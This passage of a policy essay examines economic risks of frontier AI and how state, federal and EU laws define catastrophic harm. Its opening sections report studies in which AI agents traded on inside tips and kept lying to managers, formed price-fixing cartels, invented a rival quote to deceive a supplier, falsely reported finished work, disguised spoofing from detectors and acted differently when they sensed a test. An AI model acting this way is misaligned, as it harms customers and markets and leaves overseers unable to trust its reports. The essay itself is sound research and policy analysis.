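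A lone agent traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. When three agents shared the job, with one gathering information, another recommending a trade and a third deciding and reporting to management, the figure was 68.2%. Lone agents kept lying when the manager questioned them directly in 31.0% of all runs, and teams in 62.2%. That is about 88% of the runs in which a lone agent made the trade (31.0 out of 35.4), and about 91% for teams. Working in a team made the agents much more likely to break the rule but hardly changed how often they kept lying once they had traded. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 75%, because the instructions and pressures were different.

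Onyame and colleagues also found that training can reduce the misconduct. They trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of team runs with an illegal trade fell from 68% to 37%. They then added a stage in which a smaller, more honest model guided a larger one on text that the larger one had written. In runs with ethical instructions and a threat to the organisation, persistent lying by teams fell from 80% to 3%. The developer is in a much better position here than with the call centre, because part of the fault lies in the model, which the developer can change.

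The closest evidence on recent commercial models comes from tests that don't involve trading. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro on more than 400 tasks each, in which they used software tools under pressure. An AI judge found no deception by one model and deception in about a quarter of another's runs. Most of the deception was falsification, which can be as mundane as an agent reporting that it has finished something it hasn't. Differences this large between recent models make it hard to argue that deception simply comes with capability.

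Some programs that break market rules have no language ability. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews simulations in which researchers told a learning program only to maximise profit. The program discovered spoofing on its own, provided it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model that generated orders learned to disguise spoofing as the ordinary work of a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell. Programs like these fall far below the computing thresholds for frontier models.

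### When programs collude

Economists measure collusion with an index:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 if sellers earn only what they would under competition, and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist who owned them all. Suppose the competitive profit is 10, the monopoly profit is 20 and the sellers earn 17. The index is then (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.7.

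Dou and colleagues applied this to trading. In their basic set-up, two speculators trade repeatedly in a simulated market, and each has some information about the asset's true value. A large order moves the price against the trader who places it. If both speculators hold back, the price stays further from the true value and each earns more, but each is tempted to trade more while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues had two programs make the decisions using Q-learning, a method from the 1980s. Each program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. It tries actions at random at first, then increasingly chooses the one with the best score.

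The programs learned to collude in two ways. In calm markets, both limited their trading as long as the price moved moderately. After a large move, which usually meant that someone had traded heavily, both traded heavily for about one period before cutting back again. The threat of losing profits this way kept each program from trading heavily the rest of the time. To check this explanation, the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, and the index fell to zero.

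In noisy markets the programs colluded by mistake, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When a large order was unlucky, it got a terrible score, so the program stopped placing large orders and never learned that they were usually profitable. A lucky large order got a misleadingly high score, but the program kept repeating it until the score became accurate. Over time both programs gave up on large orders, and both earned more as a result.

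In calm markets the index averaged about 0.75, but the programs' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% above that level. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, which at one round a second would take between eight months and about 1,600 years. Funds often train such programs in simulators, which can run rounds much faster, but a program trained there may not have learned against its real rivals.

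Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. He is right about the word's ordinary meaning, and a prosecutor would face the same difficulty. But the index measures profits, and other investors lose the same amount whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

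Language models don't need the long training period. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody mentioned cooperation. They soon set prices above the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, which is good evidence that agents kept prices high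 partly to avoid price wars. Telling agents to prefer early profits, which should favour price cuts, barely changed prices.

In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index was (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43. GPT-4 had scored close to 1 with the same instructions, so two years of progress did not make collusion worse. Customers still paid about 22% more than the competitive price.

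The index can also understate the harm to customers. Some GPT-4 agents charged more than a monopolist would. This raises what customers pay but lowers profit, and therefore the index. The market was also simple, with mostly identical firms and no new competitors for high prices to attract. When an agent with the profit-focused wording met one whose wording mentioned lower prices, the second agent charged less and earned more. A firm therefore has some reason to choose instructions that would undermine the high prices.

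When agents can talk to each other, they often collude openly, and an investigator could look for evidence in their written messages. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction, without being told to. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already described language-model agents dividing up a market.

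The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in this simulation. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in other business simulations Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier, inventing a rival distributor with a lower quote.

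Price-fixing agreements between AI agents can break down as easily as those between people. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 for the chance to take their customers. If people had made this agreement, an American prosecutor could treat the agreement itself as an offence. But algorithmic collusion requires lasting profits, and this deal broke down at once. Counting agreements is therefore a poor substitute for measuring profits.

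The best evidence from real markets concerns software older and simpler than frontier models. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, many of which seem to have adopted pricing software around 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice agreed to settle its case against RealPage, whose rent-setting software drew on confidential data from competing landlords. The landlords had chosen to supply the data, so the government could rely on fairly conventional antitrust arguments.

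### How a test can mislead

Researchers put agents under pressure partly because misconduct might otherwise be too rare to study, but the rate they find depends on the pressure they choose. Two of the four sets of instructions in Onyame and colleagues' test put profit or results ahead of almost everything else, and a different mix would have changed the average. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes instructions that threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents. *DecepEval* (2026) criticises earlier tests, including the 2023 insider-trading one, for relying on simplified settings or on one kind of pressure. Its own test has more than 1,500 cases and uses paired comparisons to show which conditions make a model more likely to deceive.

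Putting an agent under pressure in a test can be realistic. Human traders have targets and can lose their jobs, and a fund may well tell an agent to make as much money as possible. A test with strong pressure can show that an agent is capable of misconduct, but to estimate how common it would be, researchers need to test with instructions that firms actually use.

Models may also notice that they are being tested, which can make them behave better or worse. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, suggests that a model may excuse bad conduct if it thinks no real person will suffer. In other runs, Opus 4.8 considered what punishment the simulation might contain and declined to fix prices because it was "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. A model that behaves well because it expects punishment in the simulation may behave worse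 in a market where it expects none. Fable 5 also recognised that it was in a simulation, so its nine cartels are weak evidence of what it would do with real customers.

Most simulated markets also lack enforcement. Real exchanges monitor orders, brokers keep records and competitors complain, so a strategy that is profitable in a simulation may get a trader's account frozen in a real market. Onyame and colleagues told their agents whether the risk of getting caught was high or low, but that is very different from having a compliance officer read every message. Surveillance would not catch everything, however. The program that disguised its spoofing as market making suggests that a system trained against a detector might learn to evade it.

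Another problem is that the insider-trading test follows a fixed script, in which the agent is given the tip and has only a few decisions to make. An agent at a real fund would see thousands of messages, most of them irrelevant, and might never notice that one contained inside information. It could then break the law without lying to anyone, and a test that only checks for lies would not detect this.

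Anyone citing such results in the case for overseeing frontier models should also ask for the same test on a cheap, older model. Suppose a new model fixes prices in 60% of runs and an older one that anyone can download does so in 55%. Holding back the new model would prevent very little price-fixing, because a firm could use the old one. If the old model fixed prices in only 5% of runs, because it could not keep a deal going long enough, the developer's tests before release would matter much more.

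## How to judge AI threats to the financial system

Price-fixing by AI agents costs customers money, but it is unlikely to bring down a bank. AI could threaten the financial system as a whole in three ways. Attackers could use it to break into banks or their suppliers, many firms could rely on the same models and sell at the same time, or the debt that funds AI could go bad. Only the cyberattack risk depends mainly on what frontier models can do, and the debt would be a risk even if every model were safe.

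### From a software flaw to a loss of confidence

On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, Anthropic was giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Several things would have to happen before such a model caused a financial crisis. Someone would have to use it to find a flaw in software that banks rely on and exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it. The damage would have to reach many firms at once, probably through a supplier they share. Customers and trading partners would then have to lose confidence and pull out their money.

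There is good evidence that models can find flaws. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, by 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

Finding a flaw is often quicker than dealing with it, which means checking that it is real, working out which systems contain it, and writing, testing and installing a fix. Suppose a bank can deal with 100 flaws a month, and AI raises the number discovered from 90 to 150. The bank used to keep up, but now its backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and even a bank with a 99% chance of fixing each of 100 flaws in time has about a 63% chance of missing at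 least one, assuming the misses are independent.

Rushing fixes creates a different problem, because a badly tested fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect. If one fix in 500 causes an outage, a bank that installs 50 a month will have roughly one outage a year, while a bank that installs 500 a month will have one every month. The Bank of England expects fixes to become much more frequent whatever attackers do, so some disruption is likely even if defenders stay ahead.

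The evidence that models can exploit flaws comes mostly from tests, and today's models are stronger than the ones tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the leading models of early summer could carry out multi-stage attacks on small simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one task, working out how an unfamiliar program operated, in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, whereas a large bank has staff who watch for intruders. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

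### Shared suppliers and frightened customers

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, use the outage as an example of a critical service with too few suppliers. They wrote the paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial systemic risk in the EU. The outage was an accident and involved no AI, but an attacker who broke into a supplier like CrowdStrike could reach just as many firms.

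British finance depends heavily on a few technology companies. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three largest providers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such providers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that firms called many of these services critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. A bank with excellent security can therefore still lose a vital service because of a provider's mistake.

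The last step, a loss of confidence, has the weakest evidence. Banks promise to repay deposits on demand but lend the money out for years, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers want their money on the same day. An attack might start such a run if nobody could tell which banks' records were accurate. The CrowdStrike outage did not cause a financial crisis, which suggests that disruption alone isn't enough, but its cause was soon known and nobody had tampered with account balances. An attack on the records might frighten people much more, although deposit insurance gives most households less reason to run.

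In August, Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He said the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its potential effect on cyber risk, and he asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also wanted banks to be able to recover quickly and their main technology suppliers to be resilient.

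Bailey's letter supports overseeing frontier developers better than any statement economists have signed about jobs, because he connects a financial danger to how developers release their models. The Financial Stability Board's summary of the letter (2026) says that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and damage confidence across the financial system. But this is a warning about what might happen. Bailey also gave banks and their suppliers much of the work, since a firm that can restore its systems in an hour is safer against every attacker, including those who don't use AI.

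### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and so far they may have had better access to them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that wanted to fix their software. Developers also try to block harmful requests to the models they release more widely, though the Bank of England warns that these safeguards are not fully reliable. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that in July the Bank still thought it was unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more.

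Access may not favour defenders for long. The Bank's July report cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If so, models as capable as Mythos Preview would have become freely available between August and December 2026. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and running one usually costs less than using a closed model. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) highlights growth in the capabilities of open-weight models and AI agents since the summer.

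Limiting the release of a frontier model therefore gives firms some months to prepare. A browser maker can fix more than a thousand bugs in that time, but a bank whose payment system runs on decades-old software might only have time to plan a replacement. Smaller firms have simpler systems, but they depend more on outside suppliers and have fewer specialists to install the fixes.

Officials at the Bank drew up three scenarios in July. In the best one, defenders keep the backlog of flaws steady and the main burden is constant patching. In the middle one, large firms defend themselves well, but attackers get in through smaller suppliers or through the energy and telecoms companies that banks rely on. In the worst one, attackers quickly get hold of much better models, firms adapt too slowly, and a system-wide event becomes more likely. The Bank did not attach probabilities to the scenarios,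 so the worst case is not a forecast.

More evidence should arrive soon. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include advanced AI threats in its 2027 test of how well financial firms keep their services running. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which the authorities must deal with several cyber incidents at once. These exercises will show how fast British firms can recover, which no test of a model can measure.

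### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Banks use cryptography to keep payments secret and prove who sent them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

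The announcement adds pressure to replace old cryptography sooner. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that current guidance gives banks until the end of 2031 to move high-priority systems to quantum-resistant methods, and until the end of 2035 to move the rest. Officials set those deadlines mainly with future quantum computers in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards.

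Frontier capability clearly mattered here, since both companies made the discovery while testing unreleased models. A limit on release would not have prevented the discovery. The developers helped by telling the government before they told the public, which a law could require.

### When many firms react alike

Funds that rely on the same model can all sell at once, even if nobody has hacked the model or broken a rule, and supervisors may not foresee it.

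Suppose ten funds each sell their bonds on one day in ten. The chance that all ten sell on a given day is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they all follow the same model. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would notice nothing unusual.

Most real funds would fall somewhere in between. For n funds of equal size whose orders have an average correlation of ρ, the typical swing in their combined orders is larger than it would be with independent funds by a factor of:

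√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 funds, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the swing 3.3 times as large.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann are particularly concerned about speed. In a crisis, each bank must decide whether to keep its assets or sell them. Keeping them is profitable if most other banks do the same, but if the others are about to sell, it is best to sell first. AI can help a bank work out sooner what the others will do. This may calm the market after a small shock, because the banks' AI systems calculate that it is profitable to hold and buy. But after a large shock the banks may all sell at once, and a crisis that once took days could take minutes or hours.

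Cecchetti and colleagues also list speed and the use of similar models among the features of AI that could increase systemic financial risk, but they call their list "speculative". They point out that uniformity is older than AI, since risk managers learn from the same textbooks and four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems. AI's effect should therefore be compared with a system in which firms already behave alike.

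Using a wider range of models might reduce correlated failures less than you'd expect. Members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run, noted that failures can be correlated even when the underlying models differ, because agents act fast and share other dependencies (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' changes to models, which often come at short notice. A developer could alter the behaviour of hundreds of firms with one update, and a safety test of the model on its own would not reveal the effect.

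### How much of this has happened

Markets have already had flash crashes, in which automated trading drives prices down within minutes. The best known took place on 6 May 2010, long before today's language models. Cecchetti and colleagues say that such crashes have so far done limited damage because prices quickly recovered and few institutions suffered. The crashes are evidence that fast programs can destabilise a market even if they aren't frontier models.

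Most of the evidence on language models comes from simulations, such as the one in which a fabricated post misled AI trading agents. The Bank of England found in July that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and rarely to trade on its own. The Bank is working on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios, to study how they behave together.

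The survey of British firms had similar results. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, and 80% of those that answered in detail had deployed agents. Most of these agents only recommend actions to a person. Just 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 responses and do not describe the whole sector. If the 2% is a share of those 105, it represents about two firms.

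That could change quickly. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does, and signalled for the first time that agents might need rules of their own. She was talking about what firms may soon do, and the survey four months later found that few had done it.

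Frontier capability affects this danger indirectly. Firms will hand over trading decisions only when models are good enough, so better models may bring it on sooner. But herding depends on how many firms share a model and how much authority they give it. A cheap model that everyone uses could cause more herding than a far more capable one that only two funds can afford.

### A boom that could end badly with perfectly safe models

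The third danger comes from the money investors and lenders are putting into AI. Data centres and chips cost far more than most AI companies can pay from their own income. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers, to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, they expected more than $1 trillion.

Much of this money is borrowed. The hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers. Adding commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, such as guarantees and leases, brings their exposure to over $4 trillion, according to the Bank's November findings, reported in Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

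Some of the financing is circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors may then read those sales as a sign of demand. Much of the debt also lasts more than ten years, but a data centre may go out of date sooner if it can't run the latest chips.

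Share prices are sensitive to small changes in what people expect. A standard formula values a share at:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate of payouts)

With a payout of $1, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth about $33. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, the price falls by a quarter to $25, even though the company hasn't lost any customers.

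Borrowing makes such a fall worse. A hedge fund with $20 million of its own might borrow $80 million and buy $100 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, its own stake halves to $10 million. If lenders will still lend only four dollars for each dollar of the fund's own money, it must cut its holdings from $90 million to $50 million. Selling $40 million of shares pushes prices down further, and other funds may then have to sell too.

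Investors' disappointment is enough to set off this sequence, even if no model malfunctions, deceives anyone or helps a criminal. Firms might adopt AI slowly, agents might cost too much to run, or power shortages might delay the data centres. A model could pass its safety tests and investors could still give up on it. Strict limits on release could even set off a market fall by reducing expected revenue, so frontier model oversight is a poor tool against this risk.

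AI can also disrupt markets when it works well. The Bank noted that in early 2026 investors marked down software companies because new AI models made them doubt the companies' future. Such advances can also cause losses for lenders to those companies.

### How large the damage could be

Bank of England staff have estimated what a collapse in AI valuations might do to the British economy. In their hypothetical scenario, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe debt. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from more expensive credit and just over a third from lower share prices.

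AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500 by value, so they would have to lose around 90% to cause a 45% fall in the index by themselves. This severe scenario therefore implies that the damage spreads well beyond AI companies. British banks have nevertheless passed tests of worse scenarios. BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* describes the 2025 stress test, which simulated a 5% contraction of the economy and a doubling of unemployment.

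The estimate excludes effects through the labour market, which the Bank intends to study separately, and the growth in AI companies' debt since July. Staff also found that the markets for British and American government debt kept working in the scenario, and warned that the consequences could be more serious if those markets stopped working.

The financial system had a mild test in the autumn, when worries about AI companies pushed major share indices down by around 4 to 6% over three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In its November report, the Bank acknowledges that existing weaknesses amplified some market moves, but finds that little of the trouble spread and that the British financial system was resilient. That is encouraging, though a fall of 6% is weak evidence of how the system would cope with one of 45%.

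On the same day, the Bank was confident enough to propose lower capital requirements for British lenders, which could free up around £100 billion for lending. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, so lower requirements would leave less room for error if the estimate is too low. Officials worry most about several problems happening at once, such as a fall in AI shares while governments are already paying more to borrow.

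People who warn of both mass unemployment and an AI crash should check that their assumptions are consistent. Mass unemployment requires AI to do a great deal of paid work, while the simplest kind of crash happens because AI does less than investors hoped. Both could still occur if AI took over the work but competition kept its price so low that the companies that built it couldn't repay their lenders.

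## Which economic harms frontier AI laws cover

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover job losses, and their definitions exclude falls in share prices. A crash in AI shares could therefore cost investors trillions of dollars without reaching the damage threshold in any American state's frontier AI law. The state laws do cover some sudden financial harm, such as a theft of more than $1 billion by an unsupervised AI agent. The European Union's rules are vaguer and could cover more. One US Senate bill explicitly mentions labour markets, but it has not left committee.

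### How to read a legal threshold

A threshold for harm usually combines several conditions, and even a large harm falls outside the law if it fails one of them. The conditions can cover the type of harm, the amount, whether the harm must come from a single incident, what the model must have done, and what the law excludes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes all of these, according to the text in AGORA.

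The definition covers death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen cryptocurrency should count as well as a burnt warehouse. The definition doesn't mention lost wages, higher prices or falling tax revenue.

The threshold is more than $1 billion in property losses, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Single thefts do reach this scale, as in February 2025, when hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

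Under SB 53, the whole loss must come from one incident. If an agent stole $50 million from each of 30 companies in unrelated thefts, the total would be $1.5 billion, but each theft would be far below the threshold. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might treat 30 thefts as one incident if they were part of one plan.

The conduct requirement rules out the most economic harms. A model meets it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model acting without meaningful human supervision also meets it by carrying out a cyberattack, or by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", or getting someone's property by lying to them. The Bybit theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, would probably have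 fallen outside SB 53 even if the hackers had used a frontier model throughout, because people were directing the attack.

SB 53 also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form and those from lawful activity by the federal government.

Under SB 53, meeting every condition triggers only the fairly mild duties of planning, disclosure and reporting. A large developer that neglects these duties or breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. A developer that met all its duties would owe nothing under that law even if its model stole $2 billion, though the victims could sue under other laws.

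In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly's privacy committee explained that the choice of conduct followed advice from the governor's working group on frontier models to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. In the committee's view, each item on the list used to require expert knowledge. That is convincing for nerve agents but less so for fraud, which people with no special training commit every day. An AI agent mainly increases the scale of fraud, because it can deceive thousands of people at once.

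### Why falling share prices don't count

A clause on share prices provides that a loss in the "value of equity" is not damage to or loss of property. It is easy to miss because it comes after the penalties, well away from the definition of catastrophic risk. The same clause appears in the part of the law that protects whistleblowers.

Legislators added it late. The committee lists it among amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but gives no fuller reason.

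One plausible reason for excluding losses in share value is that share prices move too easily. A company worth $3 trillion loses $1 billion when its shares fall about 0.03%, which can happen within seconds on an ordinary day. Without the exclusion, even a modest cyberattack on such a company might pass the threshold because of investors' reaction to the news.

However, the exclusion mentions only equity. If an unsupervised cyberattack on a bank cut the value of its shares by $2 billion, that loss wouldn't count, but a lawyer could at least argue that a $2 billion fall in the value of its bonds would. It is hard to see why the two should differ, and the legislators may not have thought about bonds.

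California has no regular process for revisiting which economic harms its frontier AI law covers. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the list of definitions it must review does not include "catastrophic risk".

### New York, Illinois and the House bill

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word, including the amounts, the conduct and the exclusion for equity. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

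New York assigns oversight of developers to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff may well be better at spotting a financial threat than California's emergency services agency, but for now they have to apply the same narrow definition. The office will publish a yearly report from 2028, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

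Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition as "virtually identical" to the other two but lists fraud among the crimes. The engrossed bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has "theft by false pretense" instead. The firm may just have chosen a shorter word, but fraud can be the broader term because some kinds don't involve obtaining anyone's property. Anyone relying on this point should check the signed Act.

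In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a similar federal definition in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the $1 billion threshold, the single-incident requirement and the exclusion for equity, and adds "cyber weapon" to the listed weapons. SB 53 covers a cyberattack mainly when nobody supervises the model, whereas the federal bill would also cover a model that helps a person develop or release a cyber weapon, if that help isn't publicly available. A gang's use of a frontier model to build software for robbing banks could therefore fall under the bill.

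Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The definition doesn't limit which benefits count. Suppose a model will probably save companies $20 billion by automating office work, and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $20 million, so the model passes easily. The savings may count in the model's favour, but office workers' lost wages don't count against it, because they are not a catastrophic risk. To keep effects on jobs out of the assessment altogether, a legislator would also have to exclude savings from automating work.

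According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government could order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The same definition of catastrophic risk applies, so a coming wave of lay-offs would not justify such an order.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's broader earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included standards for the workforce, education and research, and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The FRONTIER Act is the text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.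 It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The European Union's wider list

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no dollar amount and lists no crimes. It also does not require a single incident, so a slow harm can qualify.

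The Act also presumes that a model poses such a risk at 10^25 operations of computing power, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can consider other factors too, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Wide use by European companies could therefore help bring a model under the Act, but the number of users doesn't measure harm to workers.

The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Developers who sign it must always assess the four risks that Maldonado lists, none of which is economic. They must also consider whether their model poses other risks, and Appendix 1 includes economic security among its examples. The Act's introduction also mentions economic security.

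That could cover job losses, but this is uncertain. In EU policy, "economic security" usually refers to supply chains, critical infrastructure and dependence on hostile countries. Mass unemployment fits better under harm to "society as a whole". Either way, the developer first judges whether the risk is serious enough to assess in full, and it has little reason to conclude that its own product threatens employment. The Act's duties on these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

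### A Senate bill that names labour markets

On 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a much wider definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

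The bill sets no threshold for "significant" and no measure of a healthy labour market. Because it joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and", a strict reader could require an incident to erode all three. The sponsors probably meant any one of them, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker's summary, uses "or" instead. The tracker shows no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January, along with the House bill.

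To test a model for labour disruption, the department could choose 50 occupations, give the model realistic tasks from each, and record how many it completed to an employer's standard and at what cost. This would be a useful measure of ability, but to predict an effect on employment, the department would also need to forecast adoption, demand and how quickly people find other work. Economists disagree widely about all of these.

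Even a perfect forecast of job losses wouldn't show which model caused them. Suppose a new model can do 70% of a claims clerk's tasks and the best rival on the market can do 68%. If the government kept the new model off the market, insurers could buy the rival and dismiss nearly as many clerks. The new model's contribution is therefore closer to two percentage points than to 70. If five developers have models of similar ability, each can truthfully report that withholding its own would save almost no jobs, although the five together may eliminate many. Even an excellent test can't detect this kind of harm if it examines one model at a time.

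In its current form, S. 2938 doesn't depend on solving that problem. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over information on request, including the model's code and weights, and nobody could release a covered model without doing so. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. But a poor test result would not itself block a release. FedScoop quotes a supporter who presented the bill as a way to inform Congress and the public about potential risks, and a vague definition is tolerable in a programme that gathers information. However, the bill also requires a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the department might recommend a licensing system. A vague definition would be much less tolerable there, because a company refused a licence for eroding labour markets could reasonably ask how much erosion was allowed.

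### What developers' own frameworks cover

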